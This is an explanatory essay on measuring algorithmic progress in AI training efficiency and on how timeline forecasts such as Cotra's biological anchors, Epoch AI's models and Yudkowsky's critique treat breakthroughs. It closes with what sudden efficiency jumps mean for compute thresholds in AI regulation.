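Most of these methods assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Researchers can check this using the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which an older method's compute must grow to match a newer method's result.

In many experiments, the loss above the irreducible level falls as a power of compute, C. Suppose it is C^−0.05 with the old method and C^−0.06 with the new one, in units that make both constants equal to 1. If the old method needs C′ to match the new method at C, then

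(C′)^−0.05 = C^−0.06, so C′ = C^1.2.

The gain is C′/C, or C^0.2, which is 10⁴ when the new method uses 10²⁰ operations and 10⁵ when it uses 10²⁵. By contrast, a change that makes each operation three times as effective gives a loss of (3C)^−0.05, so its gain is 3 at any scale.

The gain also depends on which method's compute C refers to. Some researchers set C to the old method's compute and calculate how much the new method would save. The same exponents then give a gain of C^(1/6), which at C = 10²⁵ is about 15,000 instead of 100,000. Both conventions describe the same two curves, but a published gain means little without its compute level and convention.

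Equal constants imply that the two methods perform equally well with a single operation, which is unrealistic. If they instead perform equally well at 10²⁰ operations, the gain is (C/10²⁰)^0.2. The new method is then ten times as efficient at 10²⁵ operations, but it looks worse in a small test at 10¹⁸, where the old method matches it with 40 percent of the compute.

### Where the gains came from

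Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by measuring the improvements behind it one at a time. They began with ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. In each ablation, they replaced one component with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed.

No single component made a large difference. A newer activation function (the calculation each artificial neuron applies to its input) reduced the compute needed for training by a factor of 1.17, a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44, and moving the step that rescales numbers between layers by 1.87. AdamW, the usual method for adjusting parameters, was 1.67 times as efficient as the simpler SGD. Different schedules for the size of those adjustments changed the result by less than 5 percent.

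The savings also overlapped. Judging by the individual results, reverting four components at once should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but Gundlach and colleagues measured a factor of only 1.33. An old component can look worse than it was because everything around it has changed, which they compare to a Model T engine performing far worse in a modern car than it might have in a Model T. Multiplying published gains, as forecasters sometimes do, can therefore overstate total progress.

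The study's modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and was the leading design before 2017. Adding other studies' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token) raised the total gain to a factor of about 76. This left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

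Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. The loss above the irreducible level fell with compute C as C^−0.093 for the modern transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. This ratio grows with the transformer's compute as C^0.39 (0.093/0.067 − 1), so each tenfold increase in that compute multiplies the ratio by about 2.4. An early-style transformer without the later improvements had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one, so those improvements mostly gave constant-factor gains.

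Gundlach and colleagues found a second gain that depends on scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected this in 2022, recommending that developers increase parameters and training data in the same proportion. The two approaches perform similarly at the sizes OpenAI tested, but their results diverge in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from a formula instead of training models. They assumed that developers followed the first approach and then switched to the second, which is unclear for many models.

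For a typical notable model of 2023, trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, they extrapolated a gain of 352 times from replacing LSTMs with early transformers, 3.7 times from the Chinchilla correction, and 2.6 times from all the constant-factor improvements together. Multiplied, these gains come to about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. The transformer and Chinchilla gains, which depend on scale, account for 3.1 of the total's 3.5 powers of ten, or 88 percent.

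The gain to be explained is still 6.5 times larger than the total. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, other improvements or an error in their exponents could account for the difference. If better data accounted for the whole difference, the share of the two changes would fall from 88 to about 72 percent.

The total is also very sensitive to the difference between the two exponents. Changing that difference by 25 percent, while keeping the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Epoch AI, commenting on an earlier version of the study, describes its extrapolation across five orders of magnitude as heroic. LSTMs might also scale better than the study found, because researchers spent years learning how to train large transformers and never put the same effort into LSTMs. But the same two changes accounted for most of the gain in every variation Gundlach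 and colleagues tried, so that conclusion is more reliable than any of the multipliers.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, A isn't a single number that rises with time. They estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms improved by perhaps 20 times in total, less than the 32 times that Moore's law would give hardware over a decade. The rate of improvement also depends on which algorithm is the baseline. They consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers that all use the same algorithms. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, but it doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because the models stay twice as efficient as those at every size.

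### Better data

These experiments held the training data fixed. Ho doubts that changes in model design could explain the fastest estimates. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so if efficiency had grown tenfold each year, it would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two models are not very different in design. He argues that better data explains much of the difference, and credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best case for this. Developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to carefully selected text and synthetic data that other models generate for particular tasks. They also spend billions of dollars on data, which suggests that it matters. But Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

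In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the gains from better data with those from better model recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models on different combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data improved efficiency 12-fold, while the same switch in recipes improved it 3.7-fold.

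Those gains multiply to a factor of 44. But when Patel and Han changed both at once, they measured a gain of only 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. Either the two kinds of improvement overlap, as the components in the ablations did, or they help less at higher scores.

The benchmarks also affect which data look better. The Pile, a collection that includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because multiple-choice questions in ordinary English rarely test that material. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity for useless text. A large model can absorb more of it, and would have to train on a heavily filtered collection many times. They also point out that improvements in model design made very large training runs possible. Measuring efficiency at small scale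 doesn't capture that benefit.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, reaches a similar view from the cost of reproducing GPT-2. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while a recent program called nanochat can train a model that matches it for $73, roughly 600 times less. The post attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 8 to better data, 5 to better learning algorithms and 2.5 to code that uses the chips more fully. These factors are guesses whose product is 600, so they show only that this breakdown is possible.

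Selecting text from the same web pages can continue only until the best text runs out, and Patel and Han didn't test whether synthetic data can replace it.

### Does finding better algorithms require more compute?

If the most valuable algorithmic changes help mainly in large training runs, researchers may need large experiments, and therefore more compute, to find them.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reviews published models and reports tests on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three improvements that work at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5 times. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent changes, such as the transformer, give gains of 10 to 50 times or more, but only with enough compute. Multi-query attention, another compute-dependent change, reduces the memory a model needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it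 mainly on small models that had plenty of memory, so its value wasn't obvious.

The evidence for this division is limited. Josephson's team tested only one model size and relied on the literature to classify some changes, partly by whether they appeared only in the largest models. A method may appear only in the largest models because small ones don't need it, even if a small experiment could have shown that it works. Multi-query attention also had no measured benefit for training efficiency, so it is more an example of saving memory than of the kind of gain described by the 10 to 50 times figure.

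Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI takeoff, replies that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He also notes that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer projects can afford training runs near the frontier. Josephson responds that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use hundreds of advanced chips, far more than most outside researchers can get.

The LSTM comparison partly supports Davidson's reply. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight older graphics chips, and the transformer's steeper curve was clear at that scale. Testing at several sizes showed that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, whereas a single test would have shown only a modest gain. The same approach could keep researchers from discarding the invented method that performs worse at 10¹⁸ operations but better above 10²⁰, provided its curve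 is already steeper in the range they have the compute to test.

This was easier than discovery, though, because Gundlach and colleagues already knew which design would turn out better and had years of advice on how to train it. Researchers looking for new methods have to choose from many candidates, and some that look promising will fail. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that looked good at small scale but not at large scale. Small experiments can probably identify promising methods, but labs still need larger experiments to confirm that they work.

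Whitfill and colleagues go further and assume that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. Under that assumption, halving the growth of compute would eventually halve the rate of algorithmic progress too. Their data fit this model, but they acknowledge that other models would fit equally well. When they add human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent instead of 50. That calculation assumes that the number of researchers keeps growing at its recent rate, so it doesn't cover a sudden increase in how much research AI systems can do.

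Past progress can't settle the question, because compute and research effort grew together. A commenter on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues, like the Overcoming Bias post, that better algorithms depend on cheaper hardware. This is plausible for the transformer but may be less true of improvements in data. Patel and Han report AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could make many of the past improvements in data by training models on different collections and comparing the results. Patel and Han's own experiments detected a 12-fold gain from data with no more than 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, about a thousandth of what a typical notable model used in 2023.

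### Jumps inside a smooth average

A single discovery can look like years of steady progress. Suppose everyone switches to the method with the exponent of 0.06 within one year and nobody finds anything better afterwards. If compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, as Gundlach and colleagues report for notable models, the gain of C^0.2 grows by 33 percent a year (4.1^0.2 = 1.33). A researcher comparing each year's models with the old method would record continuous algorithmic progress for as long as compute kept growing.

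Fitting a trend smooths the record further, because a formula with a constant yearly rate spreads any jump in the data over the surrounding years. Labs also adopt new methods at different times, so an average over hundreds of models changes gradually even if each lab switched abruptly.

A fit that allows the growth rate to change can suggest that the pace of progress changed, but it can't identify the cause. Ho and colleagues allowed the growth rate of capability to change once and found that it roughly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. They also found that a forecast made that September would have been slightly too low, probably because reasoning models arrived soon afterwards. But the estimated change came several months before those models, and the same procedure gave false positives 38 percent of the time on average in artificial data with no acceleration.

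Ablations and scaling experiments show individual jumps more clearly, but there have been very few jumps to study. Gundlach and colleagues found only one change as large as the transformer between 2012 and 2023. If such changes arrive at random, one in 11 years gives a 95 percent interval for the true rate of about one every 400 years to one every two years. The yearly averages don't narrow that range, because they would look much the same whether the next such change was one year or several decades away.

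## How AI forecasts have handled algorithmic breakthroughs

Forecasters have limited evidence about how often large discoveries occur, so they build an assumption into their models of when advanced AI will arrive. In the forecast inequality, most let the efficiency factor A grow at a steady rate. Some also lower the requirement R to allow for undiscovered methods, and others leave breakthroughs out of the calculation and adjust the final date by judgement. Lowering R brings the date forward by a fixed number of years, whereas faster growth in A saves more time the further away the goal is.

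### Where the models put future algorithms

Ajeya Cotra wrote the best-known of these forecasts in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. She estimated when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much compute that would take, so she used six "biological anchors" to estimate it. Epoch AI summarised them in 2022.

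| Anchor | What it counts | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network, with a horizon of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short, up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
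| Long horizon | As for short, up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The horizon is roughly how much experience it takes to determine whether a change has improved a system's performance. Cotra put the remaining 10 percent on the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

These figures are based on the algorithms of 2020. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor. At one halving every 2.5 years, a tenfold reduction takes about eight years, and reducing the evolution anchor's requirement to the lifetime anchor's would take 108 years. But the two anchors also describe different methods, evolution's blind search over all of natural history and the learning of a single brain. Weighting the anchors therefore involves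 a much larger assumption about methods than choosing the halving time does.

Cotra considered breakthroughs that would reduce the compute required from an impossible amount to a feasible one, but she based her halving time for compute requirements on incremental progress. She accounted for entirely different routes to transformative AI mainly by judgement. She expected her model's probabilities to be too high for 2025, because of obstacles other than compute, and too low for 2075, because somebody would probably have found another route by then. The model gave an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100.

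Epoch AI's 2023 model uses the Direct Approach, which bases its compute estimate on a scaling law instead of the human brain. As a language model's loss falls, its writing becomes harder to distinguish from a person's. Epoch AI estimated the compute needed for a model whose scientific writing would fool an expert for about the length of a research paper. The estimate depends heavily on guesses from an internal poll. The 80 percent interval for the required length is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and the poll's median guess was that human judges need about 53 times as much text as an ideal statistician to tell a model's writing from a person's.

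The estimate is an upper bound, since another system might do the same research without imitating anyone. To turn it into a central estimate, Epoch AI multiplies each requirement's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP on a logarithmic scale by 5/7, so 10³² becomes 10³⁰ and 10³⁹ becomes 10³⁵. Epoch AI thinks the bound is unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high, but only if models that predict the next token remain the dominant approach, so the correction doesn't account for a switch to a different approach.

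This model also assumes that algorithms improve over time, typically by about 2.3 times a year under its default settings, with progress levelling off as it approaches a maximum. The median maximum is about a 160,000-fold improvement, with an 80 percent interval from roughly 180-fold to 10¹²-fold. Each simulated future has one growth rate and one maximum, and progress follows a smooth curve toward that maximum, so it can be enormous but never includes a sudden jump. The model gives a 57 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median date of 2029.

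*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) sets R by extrapolating METR's time horizons instead. Its developers guess what horizon an AI would need to replace an AI project's entire coding staff, then estimate how much effective compute that would take. In their model, algorithmic progress depends on researchers, compute for experiments and AI systems that do part of the research, while good ideas become harder to find. In most of the simulations, software accounts for more than half of the progress towards advanced AI.

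In that description, a breakthrough could appear only as unusually fast software progress or a bend in the horizon trend. Eli Lifland, one of the developers, moves his own median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of possible mistakes in the model and shortages of data. Another developer, Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks current methods may still be far from human-level performance at learning continuously and learning from little data, but he also considers it plausible that both are only a few years away. If either ability requires a new idea, extrapolating the existing trend is a weak guide to when it will arrive.

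Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: scaling, paradigm shifts, large groups of interacting AI agents, and AI that improves itself. Several could operate at once, so a new paradigm could add to the roughly tenfold yearly growth they project for effective compute. Treating paradigm shifts separately from scaling makes the assumption about them explicit, but they don't estimate how likely a shift is or how large it would be.

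### Yudkowsky's objection

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI for around 2010. He estimated that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second and expected supercomputers to match it by then. They did in 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues that Cotra's forecast has the same flaw. The essay is an imaginary debate with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. He argues that AGI arrives when the rising supply of compute meets the amount needed to build it, which falls as people learn more about building AI. Forecasters can plot the available compute, but not how much people know or how much compute they need at each level of knowledge.

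Yudkowsky compares the brain's computation with its power consumption. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He expects them to differ as much in how they use computation.

The imaginary Open Philanthropy replies that its model already includes algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky responds by applying the model's halving time to the past. If it held then, methods from before 2017 could have matched GPT-2 with about twice the compute, and methods from 2006 could have played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times as much compute as AlphaGo. He finds both implausible. The comparisons of AlphaGo with Crazy Stone and of transformers with LSTMs suggest that both compute estimates are too low, and that the Go estimate is too low by a much larger factor.

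In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, argues that the biological anchors report doesn't assume AI will arrive through current methods. The report estimates when one very expensive route will become affordable, and by then somebody may have used that route or any cheaper one. He therefore treats the estimate as a "soft upper bound" on the date, which is consistent with a new method making AI arrive earlier.

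This reply works only if the compute-intensive approach can reach the goal. Yudkowsky doubted it would, and suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to GPT, combined with decades of further innovation, would probably work. Current models are far more capable than GPT-3, which favours Karnofsky's view, though developers also added new training methods and let models reason for longer before answering.

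Yudkowsky thinks biological estimates reveal very little about when AI will arrive, and he also calls Cotra's date a predictable overestimate. The first claim alone doesn't support the second, because if nobody knows whether the route works, the date could be too early as well as too late. He acknowledges this in the essay and says he expects AI sooner than Cotra did for independent reasons.

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky also disagreed about how soon a new paradigm would arrive. Yudkowsky thought three decades was long enough for some big shifts in such an intensively researched field. Karnofsky thought a new paradigm was unlikely to dominate by 2040. Deep learning had produced most AI breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and he suspected that earlier paradigms had changed more often because they were making less progress.

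Yudkowsky mentioned mixture-of-experts models as a possible smaller shift, though he didn't expect much from them. Developers now use them widely, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate the models' advantage over ordinary transformers at only about twofold, a useful gain but small enough to fit easily within a steady trend.

The objection is a strong reason not to treat R as a known quantity, but it doesn't provide another date. Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay about the dispute, notes that Yudkowsky offered few numbers, apart from a not entirely serious even-odds bet on 2030. A forecaster who accepts his argument but has no estimate of how quickly knowledge grows can conclude only that the uncertainty should be wider.

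### Which assumption failed

Cotra's median of about 2050 now looks late to many forecasters. Alexander (2026) examines why in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using John Crox's 2025 comparison of the assumptions in Cotra's and Tom Davidson's models with later data from Epoch AI. Davidson's 2023 model added AI's own contribution to research, which moved the median to 2043.

Cotra and Davidson were fairly close on spending and the price of computation. But they expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, while Epoch AI's figure was 200 percent, a tripling. Overall, they expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, compared with 10.7 in the later data. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of that error, and physical compute, including longer training runs, accounts for the rest.

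The effect is large because the goal was twelve orders of magnitude away. Covering that distance takes about 22 years at a growth rate of 3.6 times a year, but less than 12 years at 10.7 times. Correcting only the algorithmic rate gives about 13 years. These figures don't reproduce Cotra's dates because her growth rates changed over time. When Crox put the newer numbers into Davidson's model, the model's estimate moved to 2030.

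Cotra warned that her treatment of algorithmic progress was the weakest part of her work. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she described her estimates as very much in flux, and the report states that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. She relied mainly on OpenAI's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68 percent a year. She chose a slower rate because researchers can work directly on improving a simple benchmark, but not on improving a transformative system that nobody has built. She also thought that such a system might need progress in several areas at once, such as vision and language.

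Her adjustment explains only about 30 percent of the error in the algorithmic rate, again on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from the evidence she started with. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task that left less room for improvement than work on the most advanced models.

Some critics had noticed the problem earlier. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out how little research supported the algorithmic forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expected faster progress. He argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values for the rates at which algorithms and chip prices improved. A range of rates would have given more probability to early dates.

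This comparison is limited because the threefold rate is itself uncertain and because transformative AI hasn't arrived, so Alexander can check Cotra's median only against newer forecasts. But the inputs can be compared with data, and the steady rate was clearly too low. Alexander finds no paradigm shift of the kind he thought Yudkowsky was predicting.

Alexander still gives Yudkowsky partial credit for arguing that AI would come before 2050, either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because researchers would replace it in the meantime. Alexander thinks deep learning did succeed quickly. Cotra's model failed mainly because it got an ordinary growth rate wrong, so a forecaster who adds breakthroughs to a model still has to estimate steady growth correctly.

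### Ten orders of magnitude in old units

A larger breakthrough could make the growth rate hard to interpret. Davidson has suggested that a new paradigm might be worth more than ten orders of magnitude of effective compute by the old paradigm's standards, or over ten years of progress at the 2020 to 2025 pace. By the new paradigm's standards, algorithmic efficiency might improve by only a couple of orders of magnitude.

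In his example, each doubling of compute under the new paradigm adds as much capability as a thousandfold increase does today. If a lab then increases its compute 16-fold, or four doublings, the old paradigm would need 1,000⁴, or 10¹², times as much compute to achieve the same improvement. Progress would therefore be twelve orders of magnitude when measured in old-paradigm compute, but only 1.2, all of it from hardware, when measured in new-paradigm compute.

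In Davidson's example, the old method's compute must rise with about the tenth power of the new method's to match its performance. The gain also grew with compute in the comparison of loss curves with exponents of 0.05 and 0.06, but more slowly.

One reader objected that effective compute already means the compute the old paradigm would need to reach a given capability, so any improvement in capability must count as growth in effective compute. If the old paradigm could never match the new one, that growth would be infinite. Davidson's point is compatible with this definition, but it shows that the definition doesn't help forecasters much. If A triples each year, it takes about 21 years to grow by ten orders of magnitude, so a model fitted to the old trend would place the new paradigm's capabilities decades away until the paradigm arrived. Afterwards, efficiency gains that were modest in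 the new units could still amount to the fastest progress in the history of AI.

Davidson presents this as a possibility and doesn't estimate how likely it is. No gain measured so far is nearly that large, and even the transformer's extrapolated gain over the LSTM is only between two and three orders of magnitude.

### The case for steady trends

Extrapolating trends has worked well in several cases. Alexander notes that the scaling laws have mostly held and that Cotra was mostly right to expect smooth, measurable progress. He sees only two clear changes in the trends. Training runs began to grow faster around 2010, and time horizons began to grow faster around 2024, when developers started letting models use more compute for each answer. He considers the later change too small to explain much of Cotra's error.

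*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* makes a similar case using older forecasts. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s. The model's developers think those predictions hold up well against what most people at the time would have said, and that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone. Karnofsky considers Moravec's 1988 prediction impressive, given that nobody yet knew how to build the technology.

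These judgements rely partly on the expectation that human-level AI is close. If it arrives in 2060, Kurzweil and Legg will have been about as wrong as Cotra's critics now think she was. In 1999, Moravec also revised his predicted date from 2010 to 2040, so forecasters can choose which of his predictions to count.

The smooth record since 2020 is also too short to rule out occasional jumps. If a major breakthrough had a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, there would be about a 74 percent chance of seeing none in six years. Someone who initially thought rates of zero and 5 percent were equally likely should now assign a probability of only 58 percent to zero and 42 percent to 5 percent. The record is stronger evidence against a rate of 20 percent, which would produce six years without a breakthrough only 26 percent of the time.

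No published survey appears to ask experts for the yearly chance of a new paradigm and its likely size. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that a 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median date of 2047 or 2116 for human-level AI, depending on the definition, and that the wording of the questions hugely affected the answers. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with those of experienced forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The forecasters predicted hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency, but an efficiency forecast mixes gradual improvement with any jumps. In an internal poll, Epoch AI asked how far algorithms could ultimately improve, not how suddenly.

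### Steady growth with random jumps

A simple model can show how much those two missing numbers matter. Suppose the task needs 10⁶ times as much effective compute as anyone has today, and effective compute grows 12-fold a year, as it would if physical compute grew fourfold and algorithms improved threefold. Without jumps, the wait is

log(10⁶) / log(12) ≈ 5.6 years.

Now suppose that each year there is also a 5 percent chance of a discovery that makes algorithms 10⁴ times as efficient. After three years, ordinary growth has supplied a factor of 1,728, which leaves a gap of about 580. One jump in that time is more than enough to close it, so the chance of success by year three rises from zero to

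1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14 percent.

Adding these jumps to the model doesn't change the median date, because there is about a 75 percent chance that no jump occurs within 5.6 years, in which case the task becomes feasible when the steady forecast predicted. The average wait falls only from 5.6 to about 4.9 years. A forecaster who publishes just a median would therefore report the same date as before, even though the chance of a much earlier arrival is now substantial. The median moves only if the yearly chance of a jump exceeds about 12 percent.

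The next table gives the chance of closing the gap by year three for other assumptions, with at most one jump a year.

| Size of each jump | 1% chance a year | 5% chance a year | 20% chance a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | under 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 100-fold | 0.03% | 0.7% | 10% |
| 10⁴-fold | 3% | 14% | 49% |
| 10⁶-fold | 3% | 14% | 49% |

The size of a jump matters a lot up to the remaining 580-fold gap. Any single larger jump closes that gap, so extra size only makes the task feasible sooner. A 10⁶-fold discovery would be enough immediately, while a 10⁴-fold one would also need about 1.9 years of ordinary growth. A jump of around 350-fold, about the size of the transformer's extrapolated gain, couldn't close the gap until year 3.2, even if somebody found it tomorrow.

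The imaginary Open Philanthropy in Yudkowsky's essay asks why algorithmic breakthroughs can't be included in the average rate of progress. A 5 percent yearly chance of a 10⁴-fold jump adds an average of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. Spreading that evenly raises annual growth in effective compute from 12-fold to about 19-fold and puts success 4.7 years away. Under that forecast, success is impossible by year three and certain by year five. With random jumps, the chance is 14 percent by year three and 23 percent by year five. Both versions have the same long-run average growth, but they would justify very different preparations.

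History provides little evidence about how often jumps occur. Estimates based on the transformer range from one every 400 years to one every two years. If a single future jump were large enough to close the gap in year three, the chance of success by then would be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 78 percent.

The model's simplifications could also mislead. Part of the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms came from the transformer, so adding new jumps may count some of that progress twice. A real discovery might take years to spread or help only in very large training runs. In the model, jumps only shorten the time to the goal, but current methods might be unable to reach it without one.

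Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that current methods will stall, so that only a jump can close the gap. With the same 5 percent yearly chance of a 10⁴-fold jump, the probability of success by year three is still 14 percent and the median is still 5.6 years. But the probability of success by year ten falls from 100 to 82 percent, and it doesn't reach 90 percent until year 21. A forecast that assumes steady progress therefore leaves out both the possibility that a missing breakthrough delays AI by decades and the possibility that an unexpected one brings it forward by years.

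### Compute thresholds in regulation

Some laws use training compute to decide which AI models need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Both thresholds are set in physical compute, because regulators can check it more easily than capability and developers can estimate it before training begins.

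If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, matching a model that now takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train will take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in three years. A regulator who wanted to keep covering the same capability could lower the compute threshold on a schedule.

A sudden algorithmic improvement leaves no time to follow a schedule. At Epoch AI's 2023 estimate of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the computation for a 10²⁵-FLOP training run costs about $25 million. If algorithms became 10⁴ times more efficient, a developer could match the result with 10²¹ FLOP, or about $2,500. Data, staff and failed experiments would add to the cost, but many more people could afford to try.

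The threshold would still cover the largest developers, who would probably combine the new method with as much compute as before, but it would miss smaller developers whose models had the capabilities that originally justified the oversight. Setting the threshold 10⁴ times lower in advance would avoid this, but at 10²¹ FLOP it would cover even the typical notable model of 2023. Most of the models it covered would not be the ones regulators were worried about.

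The AI Act addresses part of the problem by allowing the European Commission to designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and by requiring the Commission to update the threshold as algorithms improve. How well this works depends on how quickly the Commission notices a change. If a 10⁴-fold jump had a 5 percent chance of happening each year, a regulator that reviewed its threshold every five years would have about a 23 percent chance of facing at least one between reviews.

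Regulators could instead set the threshold in effective compute, but they would have to choose a reference algorithm and a scale at which to compare it. In Davidson's example, the same increase in training compute is 16-fold in the new paradigm's units and 10¹²-fold in the old one's. Testing a model's capabilities directly avoids that choice, but developers can do this only after at least some of the training.
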